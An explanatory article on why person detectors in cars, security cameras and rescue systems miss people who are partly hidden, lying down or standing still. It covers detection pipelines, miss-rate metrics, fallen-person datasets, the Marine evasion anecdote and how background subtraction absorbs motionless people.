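# How computer vision misses people who are partly hidden or not moving

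## How person detectors work, and what counts as a miss

A person detector is a program that finds people in camera images. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Cars use person detectors to brake for pedestrians, security cameras use them to watch fences and doorways, and rescue teams use them to search aerial images. A miss, or false negative, is a person who is present but has no matching accepted detection.

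Occlusion, which occurs when something nearer to the sensor hides part or all of a person, has long been a hard problem. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on street scenes filmed from a car missed 27% of the pedestrians who were largely hidden and 3% of those in plain view. Some systems also lose people who stand, crouch or lie still, while for others movement makes no difference, depending on how each system processes its images.

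### From a picture to a list of people

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen photographs a street. A woman is crossing in full view. A man stands on the kerb behind a parked car, with only his head and shoulders showing above the roof.

The detector first passes the image through a neural network called the backbone, which turns the pixels into feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and larger shapes. Later stages use these maps to locate people. If a distant person is smaller than the grid spacing, the box marking that person may contain no grid point, and the person then contributes nothing to training. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in YOLO, a widely deployed family of detectors that their company develops, and change the training procedure to fix it.

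Next, the detector chooses candidate boxes, starting from a dense grid of template boxes of various sizes and proportions laid over the image. As Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's in the Black Box?*, a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN then uses a small network to select the thousand or so templates most likely to contain an object of any kind. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet keeps all of them, which means 163,206 boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. If no candidate box covers the man behind the car, the later steps cannot detect him.

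For each candidate box, one component adjusts the edges and another scores the contents as a person, some other category, or background. The woman fills nearly all of her box, while a car takes up most of the man's, so her person score might be 0.95 and his 0.35.

The software discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold. A person whose score falls between 0.3 and 0.5 is detected at a threshold of 0.3 but missed at 0.5. No setting is simply correct, because a lower threshold detects more real people but also mistakes more lampposts and shop-window dummies for people. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that, for the driver-assistance systems then on the market, finding about 90% of people was acceptable as long as there were essentially no false alarms. That trade-off favours a high threshold, which misses more people with middling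 scores.

Several candidates usually settle on the same person, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. A common limit for NMS is 0.5, and in a crowd NMS can delete the box of a second, real person. Some newer detectors don't use NMS. Their training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and treats every other prediction as background, which discourages duplicates, according to *MDS-DETR* (2026). YOLO26 also works without NMS, though Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks (the older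 and still very common type) still use it.

So a detector can lose the man at several steps. To find out which steps matter most, Miller and colleagues traced every miss by two detectors to the step that caused it. On COCO, a general photo collection with 80 categories of object, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
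|---|---|---|
| No candidate box on the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Object scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Object taken for another category | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Good box deleted in favour of a worse one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The most common failure by far is a box in the right place with too low a score. In all of these cases in Faster R-CNN, the candidate stage had rated the region as likely to contain an object, but a later stage discarded it. These figures cover bottles and buses as well as people, and both detectors were several years old at the time, so the exact shares probably don't carry over to a modern pedestrian system, but the general pattern is plausible for hidden people. Activity maps in *DensePed-Lite* (2026) show a baseline detector responding weakly or not at all to pedestrians behind obstacles and at the edges of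 the image. These maps are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A car uses a tracker, software that links detections over time into one moving or standing object. The tracker usually predicts from a person's recent positions where the box should be in the next frame, then looks for a new detection that fits. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) point out in *ByteTrack* that most trackers accept only detections that score above a threshold such as 0.5. They show a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something hides him, and the track disappears even though the detector is still producing a box in the right place.

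ByteTrack makes a second pass to match low-scoring boxes to tracks that are still unmatched. This lets it keep following someone whose score has dropped. It doesn't help if a person has been behind a parked car, and scoring low, since coming into range, because ByteTrack starts new tracks only from high-scoring boxes and deletes low-scoring ones that match no existing track. It also keeps a lost track for 30 frames (one second at 30 frames a second) but leaves the person out of its output during that time.

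### How researchers count misses

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, set out what became the standard rules. A detection matches a person if the intersection over union (IoU) of their boxes exceeds 0.5. Each box can match only once, and matching starts with the most confident detections. An unmatched annotated person counts as a miss, and an unmatched detection counts as a false positive, or false alarm.

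The annotated box covers the whole body, including the parts that nobody can see, whose position the annotator has to estimate. This matters a great deal for hidden people. Say the man's whole-body box is 50 pixels wide and 120 high, and the visible part of him fills 50 by 36. His visibility ratio, the visible part of a person's box divided by the box of the whole body, is

$$v=\frac{50\times 36}{50\times 120}=\frac{1800}{6000}=0.30$$

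If a detector draws a perfectly tight box around his head and shoulders, that box lies inside the whole-body box, so their IoU is again 0.30. The man counts as a miss and the box as a false alarm, even though the detector found him in the everyday sense and only failed to predict where his legs were. There are decent reasons for the rule (Braun and colleagues mention that whole-body boxes help with later steps such as tracking), but a benchmark miss does not always mean that the detector failed to find the person.

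Papers use the term "occlusion" inconsistently. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which presents a set of street images from 27 cities in and around Germany, calls the quotient above the "occlusion ratio", although a high value means that the person is easy to see. Dollár and colleagues instead define occlusion as one minus the visible share. The cut-offs differ too. The man in our example, who is 70% hidden, counts as heavily occluded for Dollár and colleagues, moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons, and only partially occluded in *CrowdHuman* (2018), where the heavy class begins above 70%. Comparing results for "heavy occlusion" across datasets therefore requires checking the definitions first.

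With the matches settled, two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold $c$:

$$\mathrm{mr}(c)=\frac{FN(c)}{TP(c)+FN(c)},\qquad \mathrm{fppi}(c)=\frac{FP(c)}{N}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of people detected, $FN$ the number missed, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $N$ the number of images. The miss rate means little by itself, since anybody can reduce it by lowering the threshold and putting up with more false alarms. The log-average miss rate therefore combines the miss rates at nine fixed levels of false positives per image:

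$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln \mathrm{mr}(c_i)\right)$$

The nine levels are $10^{-2}$, $10^{-1.75}$ and so on up to $10^{0}$, or from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Each $c_i$ is the threshold at which the detector's false alarm rate comes closest to level $i$ without exceeding it. A lower log-average miss rate is better. If a detector misses 40% of people at three of the levels, 20% at another three and 10% at the last three, its log-average miss rate is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, which is 20%. The ordinary average would be 23.3%. Because the mean is geometric, cutting one of the nine rates from 10% to 5% improves the score as much as cutting one from 40% to 20%.

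*SecMLOps* (2026) still calls this the most popular measure for pedestrian detection, and says the practical reason is that a car can tolerate only so many false alarms per image, however many pedestrians are present. The standard test scores each image separately, but a car sees the same person in many frames, so a score of 20% does not mean that a car will overlook one pedestrian in five. If misses in successive frames were independent, a detector that missed 20% of people per frame would miss the same person ten times in a row about once in ten million tries. In practice, misses are far from independent and come in runs, because someone who stays behind the same parked car is hidden in much the same way in every frame.

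Evaluations also exclude some people, so a detector's score is the same whether it finds or misses them. Dollár and colleagues exclude anyone under 20 pixels tall or cut off by the edge of the image. Braun and colleagues exclude people who are behind glass, sitting or lying down, and the CityPersons rules exclude people who are sitting or in unusual postures.

### What does the hiding

The visibility ratio measures how much of a person shows, but not what is in the way. It is also rather crude. A person behind a lamppost shows a head, two feet and both elbows, so the visible box is as large as the whole-body box and the ratio is close to 1, even though the post hides part of the body. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) avoid these problems by using images in which every pixel is labeled. They count the pixels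 that belong to the person, then look at what fills the rest of the box.

A person hidden mostly by cars, signs or plants is under environmental occlusion, and a person hidden mostly by other people is under crowd occlusion. In the validation images of CityPersons, Feifel and colleagues found 364 people with environmental occlusion, 438 with crowd occlusion and 130 with an ambiguous mixture. A parked car hides part of a person, while a crowd also adds features of other people that can confuse the detector. The boxes around people in a crowd also overlap, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) can discard a correct box as a duplicate.

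In street video from around Los Angeles, Dollár and colleagues found that over 70% of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame. The feet and lower body were hidden most often, presumably because most obstacles stand on the ground. Training on street images therefore gives detectors many examples of people with hidden legs but few of people with hidden heads. When Braun and colleagues reviewed the people their best detector had missed, they found that those with hidden heads were particularly hard for it to detect.

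The edge of the image can cut a person off even when nothing is standing in front of them. Researchers classify these cases differently. Dollár and colleagues leave them out, Braun and colleagues give them their own label, and Feifel and colleagues count them as environmental occlusion. They are better kept separate from occlusion by objects because the remedy is different. A wider lens or a second camera may bring the rest of the person into view, but may not help with someone behind a van.

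The vehicle's own body can also hide people. A small child directly in front of the bonnet, or a person on the ground against a wheel, can be below the line of sight of every camera on the car. Unlike the area hidden by a row of parked cars, this blind area moves with the vehicle, and its designers can work out its shape in advance.

### When standing still matters

A detector that works on single images cannot register movement, so standing still cannot in itself make a person harder to detect. The closest thing to an effect is that people who stand with their legs together have slightly narrower boxes than people in mid-stride. Dollár and colleagues suspect that this explains the small difference in average width-to-height ratio between the boxes in one older dataset (0.33) and those in their own (0.41).

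Stillness matters when detection depends on change. Many fixed cameras use background subtraction, which finds objects by comparing each video frame with a learned picture of the empty scene. A person who stays still long enough can become part of that picture.

Keeping still also matters when it comes with an unusual posture. People who keep still for long often sit, crouch or lie down, but pedestrian datasets contain mostly people on their feet. In CityPersons, 83% of the annotated people are walking, running or standing and 5% are sitting, and the baseline detectors trained only on the upright pedestrians. The template boxes can add to the problem if they have the proportions of upright people. A template of 50 by 120 pixels, centred on a lying person whose box is 120 by 50, has an IoU with it of only 0.26. The adjustment step can reshape the box, so the mismatch makes detection harder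 but not impossible. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect when household objects were turned to odd angles in front of a robot. Confusion with other categories became the main cause of misses, which they attributed to a lack of such views in the training images. A person missed because of their posture would not necessarily be detected if they waved an arm.

The remaining case is software that relies on past movement. Suppose a pedestrian with a box 50 pixels wide is walking across the picture at 5 pixels per frame, and stops just as a passing cyclist hides him. If the tracker keeps moving his predicted box at the same speed, it will be 35 pixels ahead of him after seven frames, about a quarter of a second. The IoU of the predicted box and the real one is then 0.18, and ByteTrack, for example, rejects matches below 0.2. The detector may find him again at once with a high score, but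 the tracker would treat him as a new person with no history. Prediction has the opposite weakness with people who have been standing for a while, because their past stillness is a poor guide to when they will step off the kerb.

### Four different failures

After a collision, people often say the computer "didn't see" the pedestrian. That phrase can refer to any of four events, which need different fixes.

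The system may never have detected the person, although part of the body was in the image. The fault then lies with the detector, its training data or its threshold. Or the system may have detected the person and then lost them, because the detection score fell when they passed behind an obstacle or because the tracker failed to link them from one frame to the next. A better detector might help a little in that case, and a tracker with a longer memory might help more. The system may also have tracked the person throughout but misjudged their movement, for instance by expecting someone at the kerb to stay there. More training images of half-hidden people would not fix that error.

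The person may also have been hidden from every sensor until it was too late to brake. Distinguishing this from a failure to detect requires the recorded images. Distinguishing a failure to detect from a lost track also requires the software's intermediate outputs, which outsiders seldom get. The miss rate leaves out people who were completely hidden, because annotators draw boxes only around people who are at least partly visible. A detector with a perfect score could therefore still give no warning of a child who is wholly behind a van.

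## People in unusual postures: the Marine test and fallen-person detection

A detector trained almost entirely on upright people may miss someone who crouches, lies down or rolls along the ground. The best-known story of this comes from Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that worked on ways to warn squads about approaching people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard it from Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

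### The Marine test

According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to touch the robot before it detected them. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them.

Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. Task & Purpose doesn't describe how the other three avoided detection. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the somersaulting distance as 300 yards. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the technology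 as motion detection in one sentence and as an algorithm for detecting walking humans in the next. All of these accounts go back to the same book, which relies on Root's recollection, so they can't confirm one another.

The story is weak evidence. The accounts include no error rates, confidence threshold or description of the detector. None mentions a Marine who simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day, and without that comparison there is no way to tell how well the system was working. Eight attempts are also very few. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that caught 31% of such approaches would still miss eight in a row about 5% of the time. They were not fully independent, because two of the pairs came in together. The Marines were also trying to win and had spent six days with the system beforehand, so their success is little guide to how well it would detect someone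 who happens to crouch. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023.

The tricks also exploited different weaknesses. Only the somersaults clearly involve posture, because nothing stood between those two Marines and the sensor. The tree was an occluding object that moved with the person behind it. The box seems to have hidden its occupants completely, which would have left no human shape in the image to detect. A sentry would be suspicious of a box that creeps closer, but a person detector has no knowledge about boxes. Since these Marines were all moving, the trial provides no evidence about people who keep still.

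### Distribution shift

Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Training adjusts a detector's network to reduce its average error on the training images. If every person in those images is walking, a tall, narrow shape with a head at the top and legs at the bottom is a reliable clue, and the network can learn to depend on it. Training doesn't correct this dependence because the images contain no people without that shape.

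A few unusual postures in the training data may not help much either. Let $w_k$ be the share of people in posture $k$ and $m_k$ the detector's miss rate for that posture. The overall miss rate is then

$$M=\sum_k w_k\,m_k$$

Suppose 98% of the people in a dataset are upright and the detector misses 10% of them, while the other 2% are kneeling or lying down and it misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 11%. Eliminating every miss among the kneeling and lying people would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points. Reducing the miss rate for upright people from 10% to 8.8% would lower it by about the same amount, so an engineer watching the overall rate has little reason to work on the rare postures.

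For the same reason, a detector can score well on similar test data and still have this problem. Researchers usually take their test images from the same recordings or cities as their training images, so the test set has the same mixture of postures. If the detector in the example were used at a disaster site where half the people were lying down, its miss rate would be 35%, although only the shares $w_k$ would have changed. A test set drawn from the Marines' six days of data would have had this weakness in an extreme form, because it would have contained only walkers.

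### Removing lying people from the training data

In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) directly tested the effect of training data. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. Their equipment, meant for rescue robots, combined a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). They trained ten detectors on all the training data, then trained the same ten again without the people lying down, and tested both versions on the same scenes.

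They measured average precision, which also appears in most of the work on fallen people. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds, or one minus the miss rate. As the confidence threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is the mean precision over the whole range of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table gives the scores of four of the ten detectors, trained with and without images of people lying down.

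| Detector and sensors | All people | Lying | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 53.4 / 49.4 | 23.8 / 0.1 | 62.5 / 62.6 |
| PV-RCNN (lidar) | 38.6 / 39.7 | 12.0 / 0.3 | 44.1 / 47.7 |
| BEVFusion (lidar, colour) | 60.5 / 54.8 | 22.3 / 0.2 | 62.6 / 71.0 |
| PaintFusion (lidar, colour, thermal) | 65.4 / 62.4 | 18.4 / 0.2 | 68.0 / 69.3 |

When the training data included no people lying down, none of the ten detectors scored above 0.3 on them. A thermal camera didn't help, even though a person lying down is as warm as one standing. The overall scores barely reflected this failure. Nine fell by 2.6 to 12.5 points, and PV-RCNN's rose. Someone choosing between the two versions of PV-RCNN by overall score would have picked the one trained without people lying down, which could hardly detect them.

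A score near zero may exaggerate how badly these detectors missed lying people. A detection counted only if its three-dimensional box overlapped the real one with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Suppose a lying person's box is 1.75 metres long, 0.6 wide and 0.4 high, and a detector centres an upright box on that person, 0.6 metres square and 1.75 high. The IoU would be only about 0.16, so the detector would get no credit even though it responded to the right spot. The score may also reflect how Kramer and colleagues removed the lying people from the training data. Their description doesn't make clear whether they removed the people from the recordings or deleted only the labels. If they deleted only the labels, the second round of training would have taught the detectors to treat lying people as background, which is worse than showing them no lying people at all.

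Even with lying people in the training data, the best score on them was 23.8, while scores on walking people ranged from 41.2 to 71.0. Scores on sitting people fell in between, from 14.2 to 49.7. The test was fairly easy because its scenes came from the same recordings as the training scenes, separated by gaps of one second. Adding lying people to the training data raised the scores of seven of the ten detectors on lying people from almost nothing to between 11 and 24. The other three, all variants of an older method called PointPainting, stayed below 4.

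These detectors all used lidar, so the figures don't apply to detectors that use only a camera. The evidence on how well ordinary camera detectors find people lying down is often anecdotal. *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020), a study of videos of shootings, reports that a general-purpose detector had difficulty with people lying flat on the ground and attributes this to a shortage of such people in the detector's training data, but gives no rates.

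### Kneeling, bending and standing with the legs together

*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) reports measurements for kneeling and bending people in simulated camera images. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula work for a company whose robots operate on building sites for solar farms. They rendered 200 construction scenes with workers first standing upright and then in poses taken from real footage, such as kneeling or bending over, and kept the places, cameras and lighting the same. The detector was YOLO11s, a small general-purpose model that they had fine-tuned on real photographs of construction workers.

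The detector found 54.6% of the workers when they were standing and about 17 percentage points fewer in the other poses. A kneeling person is also shorter in the image, and people who appear smaller are harder to detect, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison with matched heights. They used 130 people who were clear of their neighbours and of the image edges. For this group, the gap was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 when they shrank the standing figures, and 25 when they enlarged those in other poses. Height therefore explains some of the gap, but less than half.

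The same detector had found 87.5% of people in real photographs, so the simulated scenes were themselves a distribution shift, even for standing workers. Swapping one set of computer-generated human models for another also changed recall by about 17 points, as much as the change of pose did. The gap between poses is still informative, because Agarwal and colleagues kept the human models fixed when they measured it. However, the absolute figures are probably a very poor guide to real building sites.

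They also tried OWLv2, a detector that takes a text prompt, in this case "person" and "worker", instead of a fixed list of categories. Its much broader representation of people might make it less sensitive to posture. Its recall fell by 14.7 points when the poses changed, or by 10 points at matched height. The loss is slightly smaller than YOLO11s's, but in the restricted group the uncertainty was too great to rule out no effect. Any advantage from text prompting looks small here.

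Posture also affects how often detectors miss upright people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight camera detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from street scenes in 31 European cities. They used the marked positions of hips, knees and ankles to separate people with straight legs held together, typical of someone standing still, from people with their legs apart or a knee bent. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average, and the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together. The difference was nearly the same among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so small, distant figures don't explain it.

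Because the detectors worked on single images, this effect comes from people's outlines, not their stillness. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured each attribute separately, so some of the gap might come from other things that people who stand still have in common, such as being behind street furniture more often.

The gap also varied widely between detectors. At a threshold of 0.75, it was 15.7 points for a large general-purpose YOLOv12 model but only 2.9 for Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on several datasets and then on pedestrians, which also had the lowest miss rate overall. At the same threshold, fine-tuning a smaller YOLOv12 model on the CityPersons street images cut its gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points and its overall miss rate from 62% to 57%. At a threshold of 0.25, however, fine-tuning raised the overall miss rate from 20% to 23%.

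### Why unusual postures are rare in training data

Part of the reason is that people in the street are mostly on their feet, and pictures of exceptions are hard to find. For *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) searched the web for pictures of people in danger, such as someone tripping or a child running into the road. Using phrases such as "pedestrian fall", they found only 951 usable images, many of them of cyclists and motorcyclists.

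The source of the images makes a large difference. In the library that Agarwal and colleagues assembled, kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up about 1% of the people filmed by the company's own cameras and 10.5% of those in an outside collection of construction images. Together they came to 84 people out of 3,762. (Scarcity affects partly hidden people as well, though for other reasons.)

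Automatic labelling can make rare postures even rarer in a dataset. Annotating months of video by hand is expensive, so the company used software to find people and estimate the positions of their joints, and discarded anyone whose joints were too uncertain. Such software has difficulty with kneeling people. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the filter discarded them disproportionately by using four clues other than the software's pose labels, such as the shape of the box around each person and the direction of gravity inferred from the scene. The pose labels were unreliable for this check because an error in the joints could both cause a rejection and make a standing person look as though they were kneeling. By these measures, people in low postures passed the filter at between 26% and 66% of the rate of everyone else.

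These clues can be wrong too, and nobody has checked the rejected images by hand. The audit also covers only people the detector had found. If the detector missed kneeling workers more often, as the simulation suggests, the library lost some of them before the filter ran. A detector trained on such a library could then learn to miss the same kinds of people as the software that labelled it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a person's box for detector training whenever the box is accurate, even if the joint positions are not, though they haven't tested how much this would help.

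People in unusual postures also tend to be partly hidden. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) presents a dataset for farm vehicles in orchards. The dataset includes people falling into the path between the trees, people on ladders and mannequins lying on the ground. Grass and weeds hid the mannequins more in the orange grove, where the vegetation was taller. If a detector misses a mannequin, the cause may be the posture, the grass or both. Seen from an aircraft, people lying on the ground look different because the whole body is in view from above.

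### Datasets of fallen people

Researchers have responded by deliberately filming people on the ground. Many early datasets were small and came from a few rooms. *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017), for instance, recorded 15 people in two laboratories with a depth camera. *Vision-based Human Fall Detection Systems using Deep Learning* (2022) describes FPDS, a dataset of 1,072 falls filmed in eight environments by a robot's camera 76 centimetres above the floor.

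*VFP290K* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 294,713 video frames from 49 streets, parks and buildings, with boxes around both fallen and other people. The number of frames somewhat overstates the dataset's variety, because they come from 178 videos in which 15 volunteers acted out the falls, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

An and colleagues trained seven standard detectors on these images. With a required IoU of 0.5, the average precision over fallen and non-fallen people ranged from 81.3 to 91.0. These scores are far above those Kramer and colleagues measured for lying people, but the task is easier, since a flat box in an image is much easier to match than a three-dimensional one. An and colleagues did not report how the detectors performed before this training, so the size of the gain is unknown. Precision for fallen people dropped sharply once recall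 approached 0.83, so the detectors missed about one fallen person in six unless the user accepted a very large number of false alarms.

Other experiments with the dataset show that training a detector on fallen people in one kind of place doesn't always prepare it to find them in another. The scores here are averaged over stricter overlap requirements, so they are lower. YOLOv5 scored 39.8 on park scenes after training on streets and 69.2 after training on parks. Training on parks instead of streets didn't lower its score on street scenes, perhaps because the park videos supplied several times as many frames.

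Distribution shift does not always explain a drop in score under new conditions, though. YOLOv5 trained on daytime videos scored 79.4 by day and 39.2 at night, but a version trained on night videos reached only 41.4 on the same night scenes. Retraining therefore recovered only about two points, and most of the drop came from the darkness or from the smaller supply of night videos.

Adding synthetic images to the training data is another possible remedy. Huang and Ramanan used a game engine to place animated people in front of photographed backgrounds, then trained a second network to select the rendered images that were hardest to distinguish from real photographs of people in danger. With these images added, their detector outperformed others trained only on real images, although its design may explain part of the gain. Rotating existing images is easier, but the kind of rotation matters.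 Kramer and colleagues included random rotations in their training, and scores for people lying down still collapsed. In lidar work, such rotations normally turn the scene about a vertical axis, which leaves everyone upright. Turning a camera image on its side does produce a horizontal person, but it also turns the ground and shadows, and the limbs of someone lying down are seldom positioned like those of someone walking.

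Well-documented misses of fallen people are hard to find outside these datasets. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, Maxwell (2026) reports a San Francisco father's claim that a robotaxi nearly struck his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a crosswalk. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away, and Waymo says its sensors had detected the pedestrians, so the incident does not show a detection failure.

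Elderly people most need fall alarms, but most of the volunteers who act out falls for researchers are younger. *SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal et al., 2026) presents 5,406 recorded falls by 46 adults aged 18 to 58. Lamsal et al. consider this age range an improvement, because the volunteers in one widely used earlier dataset were all between 18 and 24. *OmniFall* combines eight staged datasets with videos of genuine accidents, so researchers can test how well a system trained on acted falls detects real ones.

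*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) compares results from a laboratory and an occupied home, which gives an idea of how large that difference can be. Junca and Junca work for a company developing a fall alarm based on thermal images of just 32 by 24 pixels. They gave short clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model that accepts video, and asked it in words whether somebody had fallen, without training it for the task. In the laboratory recordings, it recognised 69% of the falls by held-out volunteers, excluding falls from bed. It raised no false alarms in 499 clips without a fall, some of which showed people lying on the floor and getting up. Two conventional detectors trained on the laboratory data caught nearly every fall there, but in the home they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day. The higher rate is about one an hour, and whoever receives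 the alarms would probably soon stop responding.

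## Fixed cameras that look for movement, and the person who stands still

A camera fixed to a wall, unlike one in a car, records a background that hardly changes. Software can therefore find people by detecting which parts of the picture have changed, without using any information about what a person looks like. Unusual postures cause far less trouble for this method, because a person who crawls changes the picture much as a person who walks does. However, it can miss someone who stops moving, because they no longer change the picture.

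### Frame differencing and running averages

The simplest method, frame differencing, subtracts each video frame from the one before and marks every pixel whose brightness changed by more than a set amount. A woman walking across a car park shows up mainly as two strips, one where her body has just covered the tarmac and one where it has just uncovered it. The middle of a plain coat isn't marked because it looks the same from frame to frame. If she stops, the method no longer detects her from the next frame on.

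Background subtraction compares each frame with a learned picture of the empty scene instead. The idea is older than video. *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (2013) traces it to the 19th century, when a photographer could remove moving objects from a scene by exposing the film for much longer than they took to cross it. Software gets a similar effect with a running average. If $I_t$ is a pixel's brightness in frame $t$, its background value is

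$$B_t=(1-\alpha)\,B_{t-1}+\alpha I_t$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each new frame counts.

Say the tarmac has a brightness of 100 and the coat 160, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The software marks differences above 25, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. While the woman stands still, the background value under her coat rises from 100 towards 160. After 88 frames, or 3.5 seconds at 25 frames a second, it has passed 135 and the software stops marking her. If she walks off then, the bare tarmac differs from the background value by 35, so the software marks an empty patch of ground for more than a second. Barnich and Van Droogenbroeck's *ViBe* calls this kind of false detection a ghost.

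### What a mixture of Gaussians stores

The running average fails here because it blends the coat and the tarmac into a colour that matches neither. Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, avoided this by describing each pixel's recent colours with three to five Gaussians, or bell curves. A pixel at the edge of a tree might have one Gaussian for leaves and another for sky, so a swaying branch doesn't trigger an alarm.

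Each Gaussian has a mean colour, a variance that measures how much the colour fluctuates, and a weight, which is roughly the share of recent frames in which the pixel showed that colour. *Efficient adaptive density estimation per image pixel* (Zivkovic and van der Heijden, 2006) refined the method so that each pixel keeps only as many Gaussians as it needs. Zivkovic's code is part of OpenCV, a free library of vision software, and allows up to five Gaussians per pixel. In colour video, each Gaussian takes five numbers (three for the mean colour, one for the variance and one for the weight), so the code stores up to 25 numbers per pixel.

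For each new frame, the software checks whether a pixel's colour lies close enough to one of its Gaussians, within three standard deviations in OpenCV. It then updates all the weights:

$$\omega_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\omega_k+\alpha\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the Gaussian that matched and 0 for the others, so the matching Gaussian gains weight and the others lose some. Its mean and variance also shift slightly towards the new value. If nothing matches, the software creates a Gaussian around the new colour with a very small weight, replacing the weakest one if the pixel already has the maximum number.

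To identify which of these colours belong to the empty scene, OpenCV ranks the Gaussians by weight and counts them as background, starting from the heaviest, until they account for 90% of recent frames. A new colour becomes background too once it takes up more than the remaining share, $c_f=0.1$.

### How long a person has to stand still

Suppose a pixel has shown nothing but tarmac, so its tarmac Gaussian has a weight of almost 1. The woman stops there, and her coat gets a new Gaussian. The tarmac's weight now shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ in every frame, which leaves the coat with a weight of $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ frames. Setting this equal to $c_f$ gives the number of frames until the coat becomes background:

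$$n=\frac{\ln(1-c_f)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $c_f=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this is 0.10536 divided by 0.0010005, or about 105 frames. A comment in Zivkovic's code gives the same figure. At 25 frames a second, the method starts treating the woman as background after 4.2 seconds.

| Learning rate | Frames until absorbed | Time at 25 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.002 (OpenCV's default) | 53 | 2.1 seconds |
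| 0.001 | 105 | 4.2 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 1,054 | 42 seconds |

The code also applies a small correction to the weights, which adds two or three frames at the default setting. The rule in OpenCV's documentation, *Class cv::BackgroundSubtractorMOG2*, is instead to multiply the 90% share by the length of the history, which is 500 frames by default. That would give 450 frames, or 18 seconds. Someone who set up a camera using this rule would expect a motionless person to stay visible about eight times as long as the code allows.

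The time can be even shorter just after a restart, because OpenCV's code learns faster during the first 250 frames. A person who stops in front of the camera at frame 50 becomes part of the background in about 12 frames, or half a second. A person already standing there in the first frame becomes background from the second frame.

Other methods take different lengths of time to absorb a still person into the background. *Data-Driven Background Subtraction Algorithm for in-Camera Acceleration in Thermal Imagery* (2016) describes a pedestrian who stops in view of a thermal camera. With one setting, the pedestrian's pixels become background after 32 frames, and a stronger prior for the background shortens this time. The pedestrian's warmth doesn't prevent this, because the software compares the current temperature pattern with recent ones.

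These times apply to pixels, which can keep the same colour even when a person moves a little. When someone in a plain dark coat sways or turns slightly, the pixels in the middle of the coat can stay the same colour. Those pixels join the background, while the edges of the coat, the hands and the face remain in the foreground. The body can then break into fragments, and software that discards small fragments as noise may lose the person sooner than the formula predicts.

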